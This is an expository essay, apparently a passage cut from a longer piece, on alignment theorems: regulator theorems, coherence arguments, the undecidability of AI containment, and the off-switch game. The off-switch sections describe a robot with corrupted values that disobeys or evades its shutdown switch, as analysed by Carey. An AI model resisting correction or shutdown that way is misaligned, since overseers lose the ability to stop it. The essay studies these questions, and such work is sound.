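Control theorists later developed more rigorous results called the Internal Model Principle. In the version Thobani examines, a controller has an internal model if each state of its environment corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the controller's states follow one another by a definite rule. This definition excludes the fixed putter whenever the environment varies. It still includes a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length tracks the height of the ground under the wheel. The spring cannot predict anything about the road, since it changes length only because the ground pushes on it.

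One could also require the correspondence to survive when the controller is cut off from its environment. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach. The first wave either throws the rock above the waterline or drags it to the seabed, depending on the wave's height, and radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. If high and low waves alternate from then on, one can work out the height of every later wave from the rock's location and the elapsed time, and group the rock's states to match.

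The spring is the more convincing of the two. Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock for prediction, because the groups would generally need an infinitely long list. But if the waves alternate, anyone who could read the time off the clock would only need to know whether the number was odd or even. His better point is that the rock doesn't use the correspondence. He suggests that a genuine model should make predictions that the system, or someone else, uses to guide behaviour. This would exclude all three of his cases, but he offers it as a first proposal and doesn't prove a theorem about it.

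### Two repairs

Wentworth first gives the regulator an input X instead of S itself, and assumes that X contains enough information to work out S. The claim that R is a function of S now rules out a regulator that responds differently to two inputs that indicate the same state. If X leaves some doubt about S, R depends on the *posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible states once the regulator has seen X. For this version Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, the highest average score, and he says he doesn't know whether the result holds for entropy.

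Even then, the regulator only behaves *as if* it had worked out S first. It might be a large table of inputs and responses. To ensure that something inside it deserves the name "model", Wentworth adds a memory. The regulator sees X, stores some variable M, and then loses access to X. It then receives a second input Y, which determines its task, and chooses R using only M and Y. He assumes that the regulator plays optimally, that it stores as little information as it can while doing so, and that the set of possible tasks is rich, meaning that for any two values of X that lead to different posteriors, the best response differs in at least one task.

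The proof shows that M takes the same value for two inputs exactly when their posteriors are the same. If M were the same for two inputs with different posteriors, the regulator would have to respond identically to both in the task that separates them, and would do badly on at least one. If M differed between two inputs with the same posterior, it would contain information that isn't needed for any task.

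The four states show how much depends on the tasks. Suppose X reveals S exactly, along with the date, which is irrelevant:

| Tasks that may come later | What M must record | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores the same | Nothing | 0 |
| "Is S odd?" | Whether S is odd | 1 |
| "Is S odd?" or "Is S at least 2?" | S itself | 2 |

Only the last set of tasks is rich, and it forces M to distinguish all four states. The definition now excludes a memory that is constant, records only whether S is odd, or keeps the date. It doesn't require M to resemble the system in any other way. Four arbitrary labels would satisfy it, and the theorem doesn't imply that the regulator could use them to simulate what the system will do next.

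The conditions are also demanding. Trained networks play imperfectly and do not minimise what they store, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands. At most it suggests a pressure towards internal models in systems that come close to meeting its conditions. One reader commented that the post seemed to prove that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, but admitted to lacking the mathematics to evaluate it.

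The forum post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats results of this kind as easy corollaries of the standard fact that the posterior is the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. It adds that a system trying to maximise a score needs only the information that affects the score, which is why some learning methods succeed without modelling their environment. Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for his own version. His version still imposes a constraint, even if it is an easy corollary.

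In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues instead proved a result about all good regulators. They model an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in discrete steps. An observer chooses which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set K of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside.

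The observer can then say that an agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states that K pairs with x. If this belief is correct, the pair made up of the agent's state and the environment's state is in K. The pair will still be in K after the next step, so the agent's new belief will also be correct. The beliefs therefore change as a careful reasoner's would, except that Virgo and colleagues let the reasoner forget things. Since K contains only good states, the agent also always believes that its goal is being met. Conversely, an agent is a good regulator if an observer can find beliefs and goals for it that fit together in this way.

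For a given environment and goal, the theorem rules out such an interpretation for any agent that fails at the task. Among agents that succeed, it rules out nothing, as Virgo and colleagues make plain. It covers a detective whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, but it also covers a doorstop. An observer can credit a doorstop holding a door open with a belief about the room, though that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues therefore decline to draw Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion, that designers should always start by building a model. They state their result as "can be interpreted as having a model", and they stress that the interpretation belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. They do not offer a measure of how trivial a given model is, and without one a reader learns from the theorem only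 that the agent succeeds.

### Utility over whole histories

The trick of defining the outcome after choosing the rule, which made all 256 functions optimal, also works for goals. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average number. Some theorems show that agents who avoid certain kinds of loss must act as if they maximised expected utility. Some alignment writers concluded from these theorems that advanced AI would tend to be *goal-directed*, meaning roughly that it would consistently steer the world towards outcomes it favours.

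The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this conclusion doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. After each history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, the function assigns utility 1 to the action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other action. The agent then gets the maximum utility at every step. (If episodes can end early, utility must also stay at 0 after the first departure from this behaviour, since a departure that prolonged the episode might otherwise increase total utility.) One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches constantly, as it could if a random number generator controlled its motors. The robot maximises a utility function of this kind but has no goal in any ordinary sense.

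Restricting what utility can depend on makes the definition constrain again. Imagine an agent that may start in either of two rooms, each with one door to place A and one to place B. It has four possible policies:

| From room 1 | From room 2 | Utility may depend on the whole history | Utility depends only on the final place, and A and B differ in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Allowed | Allowed |
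| A | B | Allowed | Ruled out |
| B | A | Allowed | Ruled out |
| B | B | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose only the state at a fixed final time has value and every action has a certain result. An agent that chooses A over B in room 1 and B over A in room 2 would then have to value A more than B and also B more than A. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a post by Wentworth, proves a result for this setting. If utility may depend on the history, the contradiction disappears, because the agent can value both "A by way of room 1" and "B by way of room 2". A and B must also differ in value, because if all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal and the claim is trivial.

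Shah responds that this kind of restriction needs an argument. People care about how results come about as well as the results themselves, and the theorems don't imply that an AI's preferences would concern only snapshots of the world.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Other readers suggested that the connection is complexity. Most conceivable behaviours are so irregular that only an impossibly large look-up table could produce them, so the agents we can build might tend to have simpler aims. Shah replied that the twitching robot is easy to build. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't guarantee goals, but it might still make them more likely in systems that also do difficult things.

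Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, considers behaviour together with the preferences inside the agent, rather than behaviour alone. Any behaviour fits some preferences, but not all. If the agent in the two rooms really prefers A to B, wherever it starts, then going to B from room 2 is a failure by its own standards, and an agent able to notice this would have a reason to change. Coherence therefore rules out some pairs of preferences and behaviour, although it rules out no behaviour by itself. Applying this requires evidence about the agent's preferences that doesn't come from its behaviour, since preferences inferred from behaviour would fit it automatically.

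Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence was Shah's main target, replied that Shah had lost track of the original argument. Training grades an AI on the results it achieves, he argued, so strategies that go round in circles score badly, and training would remove any peculiar preference for particular histories. This is a reasonable argument about training, and Shah also thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. But the argument relies on a premise about how developers select AI systems, and evidence from training could support or undermine that premise. Shah complained that readers had come away thinking the theorems established the conclusion without any such premise.

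## When is a lemma trivial, and when is it only simple?

A proof can be empty even when every definition in it excludes something, because the proof may never use the content of those definitions. Many useful lemmas have one-line proofs, so length doesn't show whether a proof is empty. A lemma is *trivial* for its subject if you can replace the subject's name with almost anything and the proof still works. A *simple* lemma relies on some feature of its subject, and its proof fails where that feature is missing. Alignment writers have argued over two short results that show the difference, one about checking programs for danger and one about a robot with an off switch.

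### A checker for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take any other program, with any input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used it to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible. Their proof has five steps:

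1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and input, and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a harmful routine.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
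4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. T and I could have been anything, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker does not exist.

If we replace the harmful routine with one that prints the number 7, and suppress T's own output, the same five steps prove that no program can always tell whether another program prints 7. They also work for "plays a tune" or "helps people". The proof uses only two facts about harm, that some routine causes it and that running T in isolation does not.

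Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. If a yes-or-no property depends only on what a program does, not how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The restriction to behaviour matters because some properties of code are easy to check, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Alfonseca and colleagues name Rice's theorem and offer "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples of properties it covers, but they leave out the restriction.

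Superintelligence enters the argument only after the theorem, through the assumption that such a machine can simulate any program and that its language contains a harmful operation. An ordinary laptop can also simulate any program, within the limits of its memory. This ability does not make a machine's behaviour undecidable. A program could simulate whatever it receives, discard the result and do nothing else, and anyone who read its code could see that it was harmless.

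By the replacement test, the theorem is trivial for its subject, but it still rules out a scanner that accepts any program and always returns a correct verdict on its safety. Neither more computing power nor replacing the scanner with a cleverer AI would get around this. The theorem does allow a scanner that sometimes answers "cannot tell". An operator who ran only the programs that this scanner passed would never run a harmful one, but would turn away many harmless ones. Most people would call that containment, but it doesn't meet the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues, in which a machine is containable if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*.

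The published paper has the same title as the version Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had posted earlier, but it is more careful. Its abstract describes "total containment" as impossible, instead of "such containment". It also adds that Turing's result doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that approximate solutions may be possible with a small rate of error.

### Systems built to be checked

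Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied to the paper within weeks of its publication, after press reports had presented it as a refutation of AI safety research. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core argument to Rice and points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, and engineers have verified an operating system. The researchers add that developers could build an AI, even a superhuman one, that doesn't run arbitrary programs as subroutines, though they concede that such a system might still be too complex to predict in practice.

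Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs. They wrote that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must be written in a general-purpose language and must take the state of the world as its input. The language requirement is weak support for their argument, since operating systems are also written in general-purpose languages. Their stronger point is the input requirement, because a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as harm, and nobody has one for a setting that large.

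Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume that such a statement exists, as a "judge" function that approves or rejects each output. They accept the impossibility result and propose to avoid it by starting from components with proven properties, combining them only in ways that preserve those properties, and making every system stop within a limited number of steps. A standard neural network already does a fixed amount of work for each output. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle try all 2^L inputs and submit every output to the judge. For a ten-character message, or 80 bits, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 cases, which would take 38 million years at a billion checks per second.

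Melo and colleagues' less demanding method is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless stock answer. The filtered system can never produce a rejected output, whatever model is inside. This result is trivial for alignment in the same sense as the harm theorem. Melo and colleagues observe that the same procedure can make a system provably *misaligned*. They acknowledge that all the difficulty is in writing the judge, that a decidable system need not be aligned, and that their article rephrases established theorems.

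They go too far in claiming that if a system's halting is decidable, its other properties are too. For example, a program could take a number n, run machine T on input I for n steps, and print 7 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every n, but it prints 7 for some n only if T halts on I, so no general method can decide whether such a program ever prints 7. Their neural-network example avoids the problem because its inputs have a fixed length.

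Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to Melo and colleagues on other grounds. Gumbau Mezquita argues that exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. A second result is that no algorithm can always determine whether a safe system will still be safe after it next rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that this result is Rice's theorem applied to the property "stays safe after the change". It therefore has the same scope, and rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system.

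Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. A program that rewrites itself every night to switch between two approved greetings is a counterexample. It never stops changing, yet a short proof shows that it will always be polite. Gumbau Mezquita is right to warn that a certificate guarantees little about a system that may rewrite itself without restriction. Designers can respond by accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety, a restriction that Gumbau Mezquita counts as a sacrifice of generality.

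In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that misalignment is inevitable once AI systems become general enough. Undecidability cannot establish this. If every system in some class were misaligned, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would always be right, so the question would be decidable. So a proof that alignment is undecidable for a class of systems implies that some of them are aligned.

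### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would let a person turn it off. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U, while the human does. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
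- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and lets the human either permit it or press the off switch.

A rational human permits the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so deferring is worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 or −10 with equal odds. Acting and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Deferring is worth 5, because the human allows the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant decides whether to book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking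 at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

The inequality is old. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who maximises it and updates correctly on what they learn, and Neth lists similar results going back to 1931. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to this theorem about the value of information.

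The off-switch theorem is simple, but it is not trivial for its subject, because its proof requires that the human know what the action is worth and choose accordingly. The proof still works if the robot becomes an oil company, the action becomes drilling, and the human becomes a geologist who knows what is underground and wants the company to prosper. It fails if the human becomes a bolt of lightning that disables the robot at random. If the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of its value, deferring is worth pE[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. Either condition on the human can be false of a real person, so the lemma gives a designer something to check.

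### When the human makes mistakes

The useful question is how good the human has to be. In an invented version of the game, the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The average payoff is then 10(2p − 1) for acting and 10(p − e) for deferring.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 5% of the time | Defer, human errs 20% of the time |
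|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

When acting looks better than switching off, deferring pays only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the human errs less often than the robot would by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

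Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of permitting an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a discerning human, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. At the other extreme, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who sometimes errs.

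The table also shows where the analogy with information fails. In the 90% row, if the human errs 20% of the time, a robot that listened to the human but kept the final decision would go ahead even after a "no", because the action would still have a 69% chance of being good. It would expect 8, the same as if it had never asked, while a robot that handed over the decision would expect 7. Good's theorem is about the robot that listens, but an off switch is useful only if the robot hands over the decision. Neth makes the same point with an assistant that may mishear "yes" as "no". Neth also argues that real systems may not meet Good's other conditions, since exact updating is computationally intractable and some reasonable ways of handling risk lead an agent to avoid information.

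Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the machine. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

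| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and defers only on the newer code. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. Between that case and its opposite, giving the human more information can make the best policy defer less, a result that can't be obtained from Good's theorem just by renaming its terms.

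### When the machine is wrong about its own goal

All these calculations use the robot's own beliefs about U. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error corrupts those beliefs. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal odds, and a safe one is always worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. A robot with the error always prefers the risky action, whatever the human orders. The human therefore gets −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative.

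An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it and calculates that obeying is a mistake. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remains true, but it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's values. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption has failed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed such errors as future work and warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. In a 2017 paper, Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, tests whether its model predicts the human's orders, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey replied that a robot with a faulty picture of its own actions could pass this test. If it cannot tell a good action from a bad one, it will "predict" the human's choices perfectly and then repeat the bad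 action forever.

Carey instead proposes a shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is small enough for engineers to verify. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying it, because the module is one particular program. If the robot must obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the game's value to 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the switch. Carey tried giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected. This worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty but failed when it brought a small reward, and Carey left the problem unsolved.

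## How can a theorem fall short of the words around it?

The prose around a theorem can claim more than the theorem supports, even when the proof is sound and every definition rules something out. John Wentworth's research on *natural abstractions* is a well-documented case. Wentworth, who repaired the Good Regulator Theorem, developed it in public over several years. Two critical reviews appeared in March 2023. He replied to both and has since changed the mathematics.

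In this research, an abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail of a system and keeps what helps predict it. For example, someone watching a gear turn tracks its speed and ignores the path of each atom. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that some summaries are natural, meaning many different minds will converge on them. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a post that disputes the hypothesis, opens with a version in which the summaries are also "relatively low-dimensional", meaning they consist of few numbers.

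Alignment researchers are interested in whether AI systems form human concepts on their own because people care about things like families and music, not arrangements of particles. If a system does form these concepts, developers might be able to find them inside it and direct it towards them. Otherwise, they may have to teach it those concepts.

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) wrote the fullest review, *Natural Abstractions*, and checked their understanding with Wentworth in person. They separate two claims that people sometimes confuse. The first, *universality*, is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that natural abstractions are functions of information that is recorded many times in a system. For example, one can estimate a gear's speed from any patch of the gear, but the velocity of a single atom leaves no usable trace in distant patches. Wentworth's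 theorems were about how information passes between parts of a system and did not include minds, so they could bear directly only on the second claim.

### A game of telephone

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compares the world to the party game in which people in a line whisper a message from one to the next. Call the first message M₁, the next M₂ and so on, and suppose that each depends only on the one before it. Layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer form roughly this kind of chain. The argument has four steps:

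1. Each player hears only the previous message, so the information that the messages carry about M₁ can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow.
2. This information cannot fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach some limit. Far enough down the line, each whisper therefore loses almost nothing.
4. If a whisper loses nothing at all, the messages before and after it support exactly the same probabilities for M₁. Wentworth calls this equality a *deterministic constraint*.

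He concludes that, in the long run, information either passes along almost perfectly or disappears. In the party game, the words get scrambled, but the length of the message may reach the end if every player preserves it. In a sealed box of gas, the molecules' positions soon become unpredictable, while the total energy stays the same and still helps with long-term predictions.

In an "uncharitable summary", a commenter on the post wrote that the probabilities implied by the latest message are enough to predict the first, and that nobody can go on losing information forever. The commenter found this mathematics "pretty tautological", though the proof had not been trivial to them. The theorem does rule out a chain that loses information at a steady rate forever, but it applies equally to gossip and to photocopies of photocopies. By the replacement test used earlier for the halting problem,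 it is therefore trivial as a result about concepts or minds.

### Before the limit

Much of what matters in a chain happens within a finite number of steps. Suppose the message is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal odds, and each player flips it with probability 0.01. After n steps, the bit matches the original with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. The table compares this chain with one in which each player flips the bit with probability 0.4.

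| Steps | Chance of a match, 1% errors | Information about the original, 1% errors | Information about the original, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 bits | less than 10⁻¹⁴ bits |
| 100 | 57% | 0.013 bits | practically 0 |
| Limit | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The theorem covers only the last row, where the two chains are identical. Ten steps from the start, a listener in one chain can name the original bit correctly nine times out of ten, while a listener in the other can only guess. Jenner, Lang and Chan argue that most interesting abstractions are found at middle distances like this one. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy.

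The deterministic constraint doesn't hold at any finite step of the 1% chain either. Given a 1 at step 10, the probability that the original was 1 is 90.9%, and given a 1 at step 11, it is 90.0%. The gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The review's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), makes the general point that readers naturally take the theorem to mean that violations of the constraint become rarer, when the constraint can fail with certainty at every step.

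Wentworth knew this and gave an example about string in a section of his post called "The Big Loophole". Someone cuts two new pieces to match an old one, each with a small random error of typical size σ, and throws the old piece away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. No length ever exactly equals an earlier one, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. Even after infinitely many generations, the strings still reveal the original length to within about σ, so information survives without an exact constraint at any stage.

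A later summary of his project left out the loophole and described information as surviving only through quantities "which are exactly equal between two parts of the system". The appendix says this is wrong on its most natural reading, and that many people who knew the theorem only from such summaries probably missed the point.

### What had Wentworth proved by 2023?

Jenner and colleagues found no theorem behind several of the agenda's main claims. Nobody had proved universality, which would require showing that training or evolution pushes systems to learn these summaries. No result showed that natural abstractions are *discrete*, or separate from one another, so one mind might track a gear's speed and temperature while another tracked only some blend of the two. The mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, without dividing it into concepts.

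No theorem showed that the summaries are low-dimensional, either. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem applies equally to a chain of scribes who copy an entire library without error forever, in which case the surviving "summary" is the whole library. His generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem restricts the form of a probability distribution that has a low-dimensional summary, but it assumes that such a summary exists.

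Wentworth had nevertheless written that, for most physical systems, a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" can represent the information relevant far away, and that this was "now basically proven". In the same passage he said the theorem had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues objected that the claim was precisely about dimension. Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much. He had treated deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, based on physics, and now thought this was arguably untrue in general.

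Some of the proofs had also failed. Wentworth volunteered to the reviewers that the first theorem in his post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. A proof meant to connect abstractions to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem was also wrong, and he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false. These were ordinary errors, but he had stated many results only as sketches, which made such errors harder for other people to find. The reviewers pointed out that a critic has to refute every version of a loose claim, while one counterexample is enough to refute a precise one.

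One of their two deeper objections is that the amount of redundant information depends on how one describes a system. Suppose the midpoint between two particles is at +10 or −10 and the gap between them is 2 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. The particles are then at (9, 11), (8, 12), (−11, −9) or (−12, −8). Each position determines the other, so the two positions share 2 bits of information. Physicists also describe such systems by midpoint and gap, and those two numbers share no information.

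Wentworth answered that physical influence is local, which strongly favours variables that describe separate patches of space and rules out variables that mix distant patches. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, because it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. A physicist in the same discussion had the same difficulty in quantum theory and also relied on spatial locality. This makes Wentworth's answer plausible, but the answer was not part of his theorems.

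The other objection is that information theory makes no distinction between a mind that stores a fact in plain form and one that stores it under unbreakable encryption. The two are treated as equivalent, though neither could read the other's concepts. Wentworth agreed "totally" with this criticism and with the one about infinite limits, and said he had been working on both.

### Finitely many windows

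Nate Soares published his own review later the same month. He had pursued a similar idea himself and wanted the agenda to succeed. He had questioned Wentworth throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours, and had already found a two-person counterexample that led Wentworth to revise a claim about markets. Whenever he looked closely at the technical ideas about natural abstractions, he found them "oversold and underwhelming".

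Soares tested one version of the mathematics with examples. In the first, a sequence in the theorem stayed constant. Wentworth answered that its terms must not repeat, which meant the theorem needed infinitely many variables. Soares then found an infinite example in which the information in the limit differed from the limit of the information in finite approximations, and Wentworth confirmed that this could happen. Soares asked how a theorem that needs infinitely many variables could explain a concept like "window", since "There are only finitely many windows!"

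He left both examples as an exercise for readers, but the chain of bits shows how such a mismatch can arise. For any fixed error rate above zero, the information falls to 0 as the chain gets longer, but for any fixed length, it rises to 1 bit as the error rate shrinks to zero. The value "in the limit" therefore depends on which limit is taken first, as it did in Lucas and Moll's model of growth. Soares complained that Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity and implied nothing interesting about any finite case. He did not object to the reverse, which is common in physics, where a formula may work at realistic sizes and break down at infinity.

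Soares also worried about trust. Readers who see "the theorems show" expect the writer to be able to trace the English claim back to the mathematics, and he thought alignment researchers depended on one another for this. He quoted a sentence from the Telephone Theorem post in which Wentworth writes that his theorems "show that those summaries are" estimates of constraints that are deterministic "in the limit". "Those summaries" refers to the previous sentence, which begins "I believe" and identifies most human abstractions with summaries of information relevant at a distance. The claim about what the theorems show therefore includes that belief. Wentworth did write "in the limit", so a careful reader can separate the theorems from the belief, but a hurried one will think he proved something about human concepts.

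A commenter who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two defended him, saying he usually answered that he had interesting approaches but nothing very robust in the mathematics so far. The commenter therefore did not feel misled, but conceded that someone who knew only the posts might get a different impression. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him similar caveats and had still oversold the results. In his review, Soares had also considered whether Wentworth meant the mathematics only to be suggestive. Wentworth answered "Nope!" to this in a comment on a draft, which Soares reported in a footnote.

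The public record partly supports the defence. Beneath the original post, Wentworth told a reader that his results did not rule out high-dimensional correlations and that he hoped to find conditions that would. But most readers never spoke to him, and few read every comment, so they formed their impression from the posts. Jenner later recalled that one reason for writing the review was that some newcomers to the field had "a rosy picture" of Wentworth's progress.

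Wentworth wrote that he had spoken with Soares when his own estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the mathematics to finite cases. He doubted that this fully explained their disagreement. Soares still thought that Wentworth had good research intuitions, which are harder to acquire than restraint in interpreting one's theorems, and was on balance enthusiastic about the work.

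### Natural latents

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), Wentworth wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and proposed a better one. *Natural Latents: The Math* later introduced definitions that handle approximation well, which it described as a major piece missing until then. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this work into a paper with full proofs, *Natural Latents*.

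A *latent* is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations are X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural for two separate chunks of it. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in the other.

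Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. This is because anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and they have Alice's latent in common, since she can work it out from either. Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every latent Bob could choose. He could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since both satisfy mediation automatically, so each observation must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

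This theorem is simple but not trivial, in the sense used earlier for lemmas, because its proof needs both conditions. In the version for finite cases, if Bob's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε₂ bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is 0. The second batch almost always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side. A direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is about three times the actual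 value.

The chain of bits is a harder test. Suppose Alice's latent is the original bit, and the observations are that bit and its copy ten steps later. A sharper form of the bound, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.44 bits of uncertainty about a 1-bit message. For a copy 100 steps later, the bound is 0.99 bits, so the guarantee is almost useless. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, this result applies at every finite distance, and the size of the bound shows where it stops being useful.

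### A proof that failed

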